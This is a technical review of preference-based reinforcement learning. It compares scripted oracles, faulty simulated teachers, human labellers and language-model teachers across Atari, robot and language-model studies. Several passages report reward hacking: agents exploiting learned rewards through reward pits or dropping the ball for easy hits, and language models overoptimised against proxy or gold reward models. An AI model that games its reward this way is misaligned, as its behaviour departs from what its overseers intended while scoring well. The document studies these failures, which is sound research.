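Ties do little harm until they become overwhelming, because when most labels are ties, the few that aren't are especially informative. Consistent with this, Christiano and colleagues report that ties remain useful as long as they are not too common. Ties were fairly common in some of their games but never made up a large majority of the labels. Ibarz and colleagues found a high proportion of ties in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, the two games in which agents made no progress from preferences alone.

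An oracle can also make finer distinctions than the task requires. Enduro awards points continuously, so the oracle may prefer one of two nearly identical clips because of a single point. The reward model of Ibarz and colleagues failed to predict many of these choices, but it learned to recognise important events such as crashes, and the agent played well.

Many benchmarks for preference learning use dense rewards. Lee and colleagues chose them for B-Pref to keep the problem of exploration separate. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but good results on such tasks are weak evidence about tasks where only the final outcome is easy to judge.

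### Four causes of failure

When an agent trained on preferences does badly, Ibarz and colleagues distinguish four possible causes. Only two of them can occur with a plain oracle:

| Cause | Possible with an oracle? |
|---|---|
| The reward model doesn't fit the labels | Yes |
| The agent doesn't maximise the learned reward | Yes |
| The teacher makes mistakes | Only if the experimenter adds them |
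| The teacher wants something other than the true reward | No |

An oracle is useful for finding faults in the algorithm. To check the fit, Ibarz and colleagues compared the reward model's loss with the lowest loss any model could reach. This minimum isn't zero, because each tie has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, even when the model predicts it perfectly. If 80% of the labels are ties, the average loss can't fall below 0.55. In four games, including Montezuma's Revenge, the loss stayed fairly close to the minimum. It was 50% to 100% higher in Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest, and more than four times as high in Enduro because of the one-point differences. The learned rewards still matched the game scores reasonably well in most games, so they ruled out a poor fit as the usual cause of failure.

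To test the effect of mistakes, the experimenters made the oracle give wrong answers at a fixed rate. Error rates of 5% to 10%, similar to those of the human teachers, had little effect on performance in most games but significantly reduced it in Montezuma's Revenge.

The list seems to leave out one cause, which is that the learned reward can be wrong for behaviour the labels don't cover. This happened with the spinning Reacher arm of Tien and colleagues, which scored high on the learned reward. The reward model fitted the labels, and the labels were correct because they came from an oracle, so teacher error can't explain the failure.

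Oracle experiments cannot test what happens when a teacher's goal differs from the true reward, because the same function produces the labels and the score. With human teachers, whether the teacher's goal matches the true reward is an open question in every task.

### Simulated teachers with faults

Lee and colleagues argue that error-free teachers are unrealistic, and B-Pref therefore includes simulated teachers with several kinds of faults. Each teacher answers in the same way:

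1. If the totals of both clips are below a threshold, the teacher skips the question.
2. If the totals differ by less than a threshold, the teacher reports a tie.
3. Otherwise, the teacher picks clip A with the probability given below.
4. With probability $\epsilon$, the teacher then reports the opposite of its choice.

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(V(A) - V(B))}} \qquad V(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,H-t}\, r_t$$

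Here $H$ is the number of steps in a clip and $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$. The constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows, the teacher's error rate approaches zero. A $\gamma$ below 1 makes the teacher short-sighted, because early steps count for less than late ones.

B-Pref compares six teachers. Apart from the oracle, each has a single fault:

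| Teacher | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | No limit on β, γ = 1, ε = 0 | Always picks the higher total |
| Noisy | β = 1 | Errs mostly when the clips are close |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | Errs 10% of the time, however clear the case |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Judges mostly by the end of the clip |
| Skipping | Skip threshold above 0 | Doesn't answer when both clips are poor |
| Tying | Tie threshold above 0 | Calls similar clips equal |

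In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight in the short-sighted teacher's judgement. The noisy and mistaken teachers differ most when one clip is clearly better. With a 5-point gap, the noisy teacher picks the worse clip 0.7% of the time and the mistaken teacher 10% of the time.

The thresholds for skips and ties rise as the agent improves. Lee and colleagues set them to a tenth of what the current policy earns in an average clip. If the policy earns 400 points over 1,000 steps, a 50-step clip earns 20 points on average, so the tying teacher treats any difference under 2 points as a tie. This rule adapts to tasks with different reward scales, but $\beta$ has no such adjustment. Multiplying every reward in a task by ten turns a difference of 0.2 points into a difference of 2, and the noisy teacher is then right 88% of the time instead of 55%. Results with the noisy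 teacher are therefore hard to compare between tasks.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. PEBBLE did better in most cases. Both were fairly effective with the teachers that never give a wrong answer, but often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken ones. Training the reward model to allow for 10% random answers, as in the 2017 method, brought only marginal gains when they tried it on the walker with the mistaken teacher.

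On Quadruped, one of the harder tasks, which uses a four-legged robot, the skipping and tying teachers were more useful than the oracle, so an oracle's result is not an upper limit on what a teacher can achieve. Lee and colleagues don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that the oracle's labels don't show how much better one clip is than the other. When two clips are almost equally good, the oracle's label still pushes their scores apart as if one were clearly better, whereas a tie trains the reward model to score them about the same. The skipping teacher may help because it doesn't make the reward model rank one bad clip above another.

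Some of the simulated teachers make mistakes, but all of them compute their answers from the true reward. Even the short-sighted teacher uses the same reward as the oracle, only weighted by position in the clip. None of them models a person who cares about a graceful gait when the true reward counts only distance.

### An oracle with a memory

The oracles so far judge each step by itself and add up the results. A person watching a clip may judge a step by what came before it. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, by Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), studies oracles with this kind of memory. The reward depends on a hidden state $h$ that the oracle updates at every step:

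$$G = \sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}) \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

In the Key task, an agent earns a reward in a treasure zone only if it has already picked up a key. The agent and the reward model receive only the agent's position. In another task, a spacecraft has to spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off and hover.

A standard reward model can't represent such a goal, because it has to give the treasure zone the same score whether or not the agent has the key. Its mean squared error in predicting returns in the Key task was 7.8. Early and colleagues reduced this to 0.4 with a network that carries forward a summary of earlier steps. They then gave an agent both the learned reward and the network's summary. In all five tasks, their best version came close to an agent that had the true reward and the true hidden state, and in two it did better. Agents that had the true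 reward but not the hidden state did poorly.

The oracle also gave the exact return of each recording instead of comparing two of them. Early and colleagues list three ways human labels would differ: people find comparisons easier than numbers, they can label only a small part of the data, and they make errors. The experiments tested only the effect of errors. In almost every measurement, the best memory network did better than the standard model trained on correct labels until at least 30% of the network's own labels were swapped.

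### An oracle for behaviour that never happened

In some tasks, even collecting clips is too expensive or dangerous. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), proposes a method that needs no recorded behaviour. Two language models first exchange messages about the task and define a small set of measurable features, such as the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of a lockdown. The method then generates hypothetical outcomes by drawing a random total for each feature. A teacher compares pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features, and the method fits a weight for each feature to the teacher's answers.

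An ordinary oracle can't label pairs of imagined outcomes, because the true reward is defined for real steps and an imagined outcome has none. To build a stand-in, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recorded 500 real runs from policies trained on the true reward, and fitted a function of the invented features that ranks these runs as the true reward does. This function then labelled the imagined pairs. The oracle therefore relied on real behaviour, although the learner used none directly. The same 500 runs also served as the test set, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new runs.

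The test measured how well the learned reward ranks the runs, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also replaced the oracle with a language model that had read a description of the goals, of the kind a careful person might write. The table shows results for two tasks, lockdown rules in a pandemic and insulin doses for diabetes, with two true rewards each:

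| Source of the reward function | Pandemic, reward 1 | Pandemic, reward 2 | Insulin, reward 1 | Insulin, reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 noisy oracle labels | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Language model's labels | −0.43 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Language model writes the reward itself | −0.37 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.79 |

The first column shows a failure that an oracle experiment can hide. The method recovered most of the ranking with oracle labels, but the ranking came out partly reversed when the teacher knew the goal only from a description. A more detailed description that gave the trade-offs in numbers raised the result to 0.32. The comparison isn't exact, because the two kinds of labels also required different ways of fitting the weights. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train policies on the learned rewards. They also did not test human teachers, so it remains open whether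 people can sensibly compare imagined outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible.

### Gold reward models

A conversation with a language model has no built-in score, so researchers who want an oracle have to make one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took a large reward model trained on human preferences, which they call the "gold" reward model, and treated its output as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using the gold model to measure the true reward as training went on.

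The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy's score continued to rise. One method of optimisation was best-of-n, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. For this method, the gold score followed the formula

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the entire gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Measuring such a curve with human teachers would have been extremely expensive.

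Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many labels helped, but going over the same labels four times did not.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the value of additional labels more precisely. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and labelled up to 300,000 pairs. They found that the gain in gold score grows roughly as

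$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on the divergence. The formula fitted their results closely, with noisy as well as error-free labels.

Their explanation treats learning from labels as a search for the best answer. If the rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution, the best of $m$ answers lies about $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ standard deviations above the average. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about any others, so the gain can't exceed that from picking the best of those $2M$. Because of the logarithm, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the expected gain by only about a quarter. The limit $K$ also restricts the gain, because a model that has to stay close to its usual answers can't make full use of the labels.

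A gold reward model is a weaker standard than a game score, because the score defines success in the game, whereas the gold model only approximates human judgement. A language model that learns to exploit the gold model's errors will get a higher gold score. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that their gold model is not the ground truth, and they use GPT-4 as a second judge. They count a model as "hacked" if it improves according to the gold model but gets worse according to GPT-4.

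Yang and colleagues tested which pairs of answers are worth labelling. A language model trained on preferences can predict which of two answers the teacher will prefer, and by what margin. They found that labels on the pairs with the smallest predicted margins improved the model more than labels on random pairs, while labels on the pairs with the largest margins were worse than random. The model predicted only about 55% of the small-margin pairs correctly, so it had the most to learn from them. But this result may depend on the gold model, which always applies the same standard, even to answers of almost equal quality, where people are likely to make the most errors.

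## How human teachers differ from the oracle

An oracle labels clips using the same function that is used to score the agent, while a person labels them according to their own idea of good behaviour. Researchers measure the difference by having people label clips from tasks that already have a true reward.

### Human labels on tasks with a known reward

Christiano and colleagues collected human labels for the same eight robot tasks and seven Atari games on which they tested the oracle. With 700 labels per robot task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels did significantly better. In most of the games, 5,500 human labels worked as well as 5,500 oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 oracle labels.

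Q\*bert and Enduro were exceptions. In Q\*bert, the player changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them, and the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game are confusing. In Enduro, people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car, so the agent could learn before it managed to overtake. It did better than an agent trained on the true reward with the same algorithm.

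Ibarz and colleagues replaced the oracle with people for agents that also had demonstrations. Human labels worked better than the oracle's in BeamRider, clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and about as well in most of the other games. They did not fail in Q\*bert this time, though here the agent started from expert play.

In both studies, the human results are single runs, while the oracle results are averages of three or five. This matters most in Breakout, where the score depends heavily on whether the agent discovers that it can send the ball behind the wall, so one poor score could be bad luck. However, Ibarz and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the game score, and the reward model trained on human labels did not match the score in Breakout, Pong or Montezuma's Revenge.

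People also answered later than the oracle. In the 2018 experiments, the oracle labelled new clips every 100,000 steps, while people labelled them about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps. In 2017, contractors worked at uneven times, so their labels may have clustered in a few stages of training. Fresh labels help close loopholes in the learned reward, so the delay may explain some of the human disadvantage. It would have been fairer to compare people with an oracle whose labels were equally delayed.

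### Slips

Human teachers differ from the oracle partly because they make mistakes. The table shows how much information a label gives about the correct answer if the teacher errs at random, equally often in clear and unclear cases.

| Error rate | Information per label | Labels needed to match 100 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 bit | 100 |
| 5% | 0.71 bits | 140 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 188 |
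| 20% | 0.28 bits | 360 |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 842 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 3,440 |

The people who labelled for Ibarz and colleagues had error rates of 5% to 10%. At those rates, 100 labels carry about as much information as 53 to 71 correct ones. In the 2017 game experiments, 5,500 human labels often worked as well as 3,300 from the oracle, or 60 oracle labels for every 100 human ones. Labelling errors alone could therefore explain the usual shortfall, although this agreement doesn't prove that they do.

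Yet the same error rates in the oracle's labels did little harm outside Montezuma's Revenge, perhaps because the agents in the other games had more labels than they needed. Without demonstrations, halving the number of oracle labels from 6,800 to 3,400 greatly lowered the score in only one of six games, Breakout. Slips in labeling therefore probably don't explain the poor result with human labels in Pong.

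Other algorithms are more sensitive to wrong labels. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called MRN on Button Press, a simulated robot-arm task. MRN succeeded 16% of the time when the simulated teacher reversed 10% of its labels, and 2% of the time when it reversed 15%. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded every time. Cao and colleagues then gave the learner a rough hand-written reward, based on the distances from hand to button and from button to goal, and used the labels only to learn a correction to it. Success rose to 99% with 10% of labels reversed and to 46% with 15% reversed.

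### Wanting something else

Even a careful labeller's preferences can conflict with the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a dangerous underground maze, and dying doesn't reduce the score. The labeller punished deaths anyway, and the agent became passive. Hardly moving makes death less likely, but it also keeps the agent from collecting treasure.

In Pong and Breakout, the labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could sometimes earn more of the resulting reward by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

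The written instructions may have contributed, since Ibarz and colleagues based theirs on the 2017 instructions, which told labellers to treat deaths as bad. That rule makes sense in games where death ends a run that is earning points, but it conflicts with the score in Montezuma's Revenge. The 2017 instructions for Breakout first mention hitting the ball. Those for Pong mention only getting the ball past a paddle, so the labeller seems to have added the preference for hits.

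Instructions can also bring human labels closer to the true reward. For the Reacher arm, Christiano and colleagues told labellers that staying at a medium distance for the whole clip is better than being near for part of it and far for the rest. This explains how to add up the reward over time. The instructions also contributed to the success on Ant by ranking standing upright above speed. The true reward included a bonus for staying upright too, but it was less useful for learning. An oracle programmed with the labellers' rule might have done as well as the labellers.

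The human results on these robot tasks therefore show how well people can apply a written version of the reward. They give less information about what people would have preferred without instructions.

### Steering the agent

Some labellers try to teach the agent by preferring clips in which it seems to be making progress, even if it hasn't earned any reward yet. This helped in Enduro, and Ibarz and colleagues think it probably explains the human advantage in BeamRider.

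Ibarz and colleagues had expected human feedback to help most in games that need a lot of exploration. Their labeller did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. But these labels created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging it to explore.

A likely reason is that the labels reward approaches without penalising retreats. Suppose a labeller prefers clips in which the character walks towards a ladder, and the reward model learns to give 1 point for each step towards it and 0 for each step away. An agent can then average half a point per step indefinitely by walking back and forth. Potential shaping avoids this problem because a step away subtracts as much as a step towards the ladder adds, so the two cancel. To produce the same effect with labels, a labeller would have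 to dislike each retreat as much as they liked the approach, and judge both consistently across thousands of clips.

### Judging how a clip looks

People may also prefer behaviour that looks competent to behaviour that scores well. Cao and colleagues asked five volunteers to label clips of a robot arm opening a window. The volunteers saw each clip's return above the animation, as a guide for doubtful cases. In one type of comparison, which the paper illustrates with a single pair, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower return. Cao and colleagues explain this preference by noting that a high-scoring clip can still look clumsy or indirect.

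The study gives no count of such cases, so it doesn't show how common they are. Displaying the returns probably made them rarer, because a labeller who couldn't decide could choose the higher return. The labels were still useful. With 400 labels, the agent that started from a rough reward (the distance between hand and window handle) learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE.

Labellers may also disagree with the oracle because they judge the robot's decisions and ignore how far open the window was at the start. In this task, the true reward at each step depends on how far open the window is and how close the hand is to the handle. An arm that stays still in a clip that begins with the window almost open can therefore earn more than an arm that works perfectly in a clip that begins with the window shut. A labeller may still prefer the second clip.

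### Return or regret

In a 2022 paper on models of human preference, Knox and colleagues developed this idea into a formal alternative to the usual assumption that people compare clips by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip. That assumption is built into the Bradley-Terry formula used to fit reward models.

Under the rival account, people compare regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. If actions have predictable results and later rewards count in full, the regret of a clip is

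$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the highest return that an agent could still collect from state $s$. The teacher is then more likely to choose the clip with the lower regret:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\text{regret}(B) \,-\, \text{regret}(A)\right)}}$$

Regret equals the summed advantages of the actions with the sign reversed, so Contrastive Preference Learning rests on the same view of the teacher.

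Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for reaching its goal and loses 1 point per step. In clip A, it starts six steps from the goal and drives three steps straight towards it. In clip B, it starts one step from the goal, drives a step away, comes back and reaches the goal.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Return within the clip | −3 | 7 |
| Best possible return from the start | 4 | 9 |
| Best possible return from the end | 7 | 0 |
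| Regret | 0 | 2 |

If people judge by return, they choose A over B about once in 22,000 comparisons. If they judge by regret, they choose A 88% of the time, because the robot makes no mistake in A and wastes two steps in B.

Knox and colleagues tested both accounts on 1,812 preferences from people who had learned the rules of a delivery game of this kind. On preferences held out from fitting, the average loss was 0.62 for the return model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the models typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 54% and 57%, respectively. The regret model predicted choices better, and reward functions learned with it also led to better policies, but both models left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

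Whether people judge clips by regret or by return probably depends on what they know and what the experimenter asks. To judge by regret, a labeller has to know what good play would look like from each position. The game labellers in 2017 had only five minutes of practice. Their instructions were also to ignore how the agent got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip, which pushed them towards judging by return.

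A learner that makes the wrong assumption about how people judge clips can learn the wrong behavior. If people judge by regret, they rate two flawless clips equally, even if the robot reaches the goal in only one of them. A reward model that assumes they judge by partial return then learns about the same reward for every good step. Whether the robot finishes the task can then depend on the constant added to each step's reward, and labels on clips of equal length don't determine that constant.

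### The same algorithms with human and scripted labels

These differences can change which algorithm looks best. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained agents from fixed recordings with 100 to 500 human labels per dataset. They compared their own method, which has no reward model, with Preference Transformer, which learns a reward and passes it to an ordinary learning algorithm, here either IQL or CQL. The table shows average scores, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. The first column of scores comes from IQL with the true reward, and the others come from training with human labels.

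| Tasks | True reward, IQL | Preference Transformer, IQL | Preference Transformer, CQL | Direct method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 82.7 | 67.8 | 62.2 | 78.8 |
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | 52.6 | 48.0 | 25.0 | 75.7 |
| Kitchen tasks | 54.7 | 44.1 | 13.2 | 51.0 |

Policies trained with IQL on human labels reached between 81% and 91% of the score of policies trained with IQL on the true reward. The direct method also learns its policy differently, so its lead on the pen tasks doesn't show that labels are better than rewards.

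An and colleagues then repeated the experiment with an oracle. The direct method and the IQL version scored about the same as before, while the CQL version did much worse. They conclude that human and scripted labels have different characteristics and aren't interchangeable, as Preference Transformer had already reported. Someone who tested only with an oracle would have underrated the CQL version relative to its results with people.

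The direction of the change is surprising, since an oracle makes no errors, and An and colleagues don't explain it. The human labels also came from different sources. For the running robot HalfCheetah and the kitchen tasks, the researchers labelled the clips themselves, using rules close to the true reward. In the kitchen, for example, they preferred the clip in which the robot completed more of the required tasks in the right order. These labels are probably closer to an oracle's than an uninstructed stranger's would be.

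### When 40% of labels disagree

In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) recruited five students from unrelated subjects and told them only that a one-legged robot should learn to do backflips. Each student gave 100 labels per algorithm, which took about five minutes, excluding waiting time. Nearly 40% of the labels disagreed with an expert-written reward function for backflips.

Cheng and colleagues designed their method for unreliable labels. It builds on PEBBLE and checks each label against the current reward model:

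1. If the model gives the label a reasonable probability, the label stays in the training data. The limit is generous at first and becomes stricter during training.
2. If the label is less likely than that, the method leaves it out.
3. If the model gives the label a probability below 1 in 1,000, the method reverses it and trains on the reversed label.

An untrained reward model can't be used to separate good labels from bad ones, so the method first trains the model to predict the exploration bonus from PEBBLE's practice phase.

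The students labelled clips from RIME and plain PEBBLE in a shuffled order, without knowing which method each clip came from. RIME did significantly better and learned to do consecutive backflips.

This success is hard to square with the idea that 40% of the labels were random errors. By the earlier table, 100 such labels carry about 3 bits of information, as much as three correct answers. Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with a simulated teacher that reversed a fixed share of its labels, and its results fell sharply at 30%, even with far more labels:

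| Task | Labels | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, return | 500 | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Quadruped, return | 2,000 | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Button Press, success | 10,000 | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% |
| Hammer, success | 20,000 | 46.5% | 41.2% | 1.8% |

Doubling the number of labels at the 30% rate raised Walker to 741 and Button Press to 80%, but 100 labels still seem very few.

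The students' disagreements were therefore probably not random. Many may have been about clips that were almost equally good, where a wrong label does little harm. Or the students may have had a consistent idea of a backflip that differed from the experts' formula. The practice phase may also have helped, since a robot that seeks out unfamiliar positions is likely to turn upside down at some point. A run with random labels would show how much the students contributed.

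Filtering is suited to accidental labeling errors, but it can remove new information when a teacher disagrees with the reward model deliberately. Suppose a teacher usually prefers higher flips but rejects one that ends in a dangerous landing. If the reward model assigns a high probability to the higher flip being preferred, the method may drop this label or even reverse it.

### Language models as teachers

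A language model can label far more clips than a person and needs only a description of the task. How closely its labels agree with the true reward varies widely, as it did between the pandemic and insulin tasks of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.

In *PrefCLM*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had ten copies of GPT-4o each write a program that scores a whole clip. Each copy received a short description of the task and an outline of the simulator's variables. The programs then labelled every pair, so the teacher was again code with access to the simulator, but not to the true reward.

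Wang and colleagues combine the programs' scores by taking into account how clearly each program's scores favour one clip. Suppose one program gives two clips 6 and 4 points and another gives them 1 and 3. A majority vote would be tied, but their method assigns 34% of the belief to the first clip, 61% to the second and the rest to a tie, because the gap between the second program's scores is larger relative to their size. The method worked better than majority voting. Using ten programs worked better than using three, but using twenty brought almost no further gain.

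In one version, an expert also labels 15 pairs, and the method discards any program whose answers have a cosine similarity to the expert's below a threshold of 0.5 or 0.6. The paper codes the two possible answers as 0 and 1, so a program that guesses would score about 0.5 on average, and the lower threshold would remove few bad programs. If the answers were coded as −1 and +1, the thresholds would correspond to 75% and 80% agreement.

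On six robot tasks, the resulting policies were mostly comparable to those trained with a scripted teacher that used the true reward. They did better on Button Press and Door Unlock, but no better on the three walking and running tasks. In one of those three, the simulated cheetah ran on both legs, while the one trained with the scripted teacher hopped on its back leg. Wang and colleagues consider the two-legged run more natural, although it didn't earn a higher return.

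Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can compare pictures of the two clips directly. Wang and colleagues argue that such a teacher may miss qualities like smoothness, because it receives the states but not the actions.

A language model's idea of a task can differ from the true reward. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the source code of a simulated walker, without its reward function, and asked it to write one. GPT-5 chose the right three quantities (speed, upright posture and height) but added them up, whereas the true reward multiplies posture by a term that depends on speed. The table applies both formulas to two kinds of behaviour. The slow walker moves at half the target speed, with its body 20 centimetres too low and tilted by 37 degrees.

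| Behaviour | GPT-5's reward per step (maximum 2) | True reward per step (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still, perfectly upright | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Walks slowly and badly | 0.89 | 0.47 |

A teacher that used GPT-5's formula to label clips would prefer the robot that stands still. Cao and colleagues used the formula as a starting reward and corrected it with labels from an oracle. On the walking tasks, the agent learned more slowly when it started with this formula than with a simple reward for staying upright, because the labels first had to cancel the incentive to stand still. On the robot-arm tasks, GPT-5's rewards were the best starting point of the three tested.

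## Training on the true reward and on a meaningless one as comparisons

An agent's score alone doesn't show how much it learned from its preference labels, so experimenters run the same algorithm on the same task with other signals in place of the labels. The difference in score from a run on the true reward shows how much hiding the reward hurt performance. The difference from a run on each clip's total reward shows the effect of asking for comparisons instead of totals. A run on a trivial reward, such as zero at every step, shows how well the agent does without any information about the task.

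### What hiding the reward costs

Training on the true reward is a fair comparison only if nothing else changes. In Enduro, for example, Christiano and colleagues' agent did better with human labels than with the true reward, but with those labels it only matched deep Q-learning, a different algorithm, trained on the true reward.

A weak baseline can also make a learned reward look better than the true reward. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) trained agents from fixed recordings with an algorithm called advantage-weighted regression (AWR). On expert recordings of HalfCheetah, agents trained with the learned reward scored 176, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and AWR with the true reward scores 100. But AWR with the true reward had a return of only 468, so a score of 176 is a return of about 1,040. Another algorithm,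 BEAR, reached a return of 11,329 with the true reward and the same recordings.

Even a well-tuned baseline trained on the true reward isn't a strict upper limit on performance. Some robots did slightly better with 1,400 oracle labels than with the true reward, possibly because the learned reward was easier to learn from. A learned reward can have this advantage because each label applies to a whole clip.

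Suppose the true reward is 1 for reaching a target and 0 otherwise, and a clip lasts 25 steps. If the agent passes a certain position $k$ steps before the target, 25 possible clips contain that position, and $25-k$ of them also contain the target:

| Steps before the target | Clips that also show the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 15 | 40% |
| 25 or more | 0% |

Clips that show the target are preferred to clips that don't. Unless the labels distinguish the target from the approach to it, the reward model will probably give some reward to the approach, with more reward closer to the target. The agent then gets guidance up to 24 steps before the true reward would arrive. But rewarding the approach can lead to reward hacking, as it did in the Atari games.

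### Totals and ratings instead of comparisons

In the 2017 variant that isolates the effect of comparisons, the oracle reported each clip's total reward instead of comparing two clips. The reward model learned to predict these totals by minimizing squared error. Comparisons worked much better than totals on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better in the games.

An example shows how rewards of very different sizes can make totals a poor guide. Suppose three clips have totals of 1, 3 and 100, and consider two reward models:

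| Predicted totals | Squared error | Loss on the three comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 100 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 1, 3, 95 | 25 | 0.13 |

The first model has the smaller squared error but doesn't distinguish between the two weaker clips, while the second ranks all three correctly and has the smaller loss on comparisons. Early in training, a robot mostly produces weak clips, so a model that can't rank them is of little use then. Reducing each reward to its sign, as in the games, would not have suited the robots, because the relative size of their rewards matters for learning.

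Comparisons carry no more information than totals, because anyone who knows two clips' totals can work out which clip is better. The learner in this experiment made worse use of the totals, and a different measure of error might have narrowed the gap.

The equivalent of a total for a human teacher is a rating, such as one to five stars. A five-point rating can carry up to 2.3 bits, and it gives some idea of how much better one clip is than another. But Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them, especially on the robot tasks and on new behaviours such as the backflip. For example, a teacher's standards may rise as the agent improves, so that a clip worth four stars in the first hour gets two in the third. In a comparison, the teacher applies the same standard to both clips. Christiano and colleagues did not train agents on human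 ratings, so their results don't show how much this inconsistency would harm the agent's performance.

The LiRE method uses the teacher's comparisons to build a ranked list of clips. If each new clip is placed by binary search, sorting eight clips takes at most 17 comparisons, and the finished ranking implies the answers for all 28 possible pairs.

### Replacing the reward with a constant

When an agent practises in its environment, a constant reward teaches it little unless the end of an episode reveals the task. But in offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed set of recordings, it can copy the recorded behaviour even if it ignores rewards.

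Shin and colleagues checked for this before they tested their own method, OPRL. They took D4RL, a standard collection of recordings, and replaced every reward either with zero or with the average reward of the dataset. Then they trained agents with AWR, which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. They averaged the results over three runs and summarised them with a degradation percentage:

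$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\text{true} - \text{best uninformed}}{\text{true} - \text{worst uninformed}} \times 100\%$$

Here "true" is the return after training on the true reward. The uninformed results are the returns from training on a constant reward, training on a zero reward, and using a random policy. If the best of these is higher than "true", the degradation counts as zero.

| Recordings | True reward | Constant | Zero | Random policy | Degradation |
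|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | −286 | 4.6% |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 | 0% |
| Maze2D-umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87% |
| Maze2D-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86% |

For HalfCheetah, the degradation is (4,138 − 3,935)/(4,138 + 286), or 4.6%. The recordings come from many stages of a policy's training, and an agent that copies them runs almost as well as one trained on the true reward. In Maze2D, a ball has to reach a fixed target, but the recordings show it travelling between random points, so copying them doesn't get the ball to the target. The degradation there is (104.4 − 56.5)/(104.4 − 49.5), or 87%.

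These figures change how the results of OPRL look. The method works as follows:

1. It cuts the recordings into clips and asks for labels on a few pairs.
2. It trains several reward networks on the labels and asks next about a pair on which they disagree.
3. When the labels run out, it uses the learned reward to score every recorded step.
4. It trains a policy on the scored recordings with an ordinary offline algorithm.

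On Hopper-medium-replay, OPRL scored 98.4 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is training on the true reward. On the same scale, the constant reward scores 100 × (1,127 − 18)/(1,046 − 18) = 108, and the zero reward scores 91. The learned reward scores between two rewards that contain no information, so the result is no evidence that the agent learned anything from the labels.

On Maze2D-umaze, OPRL scored 93.5 with at most 15 labels. This is lower than its score on Hopper but much better evidence that the learned reward helped, because on Maze2D-umaze training with a constant reward scored only 13 and training with zero reward scored 10.

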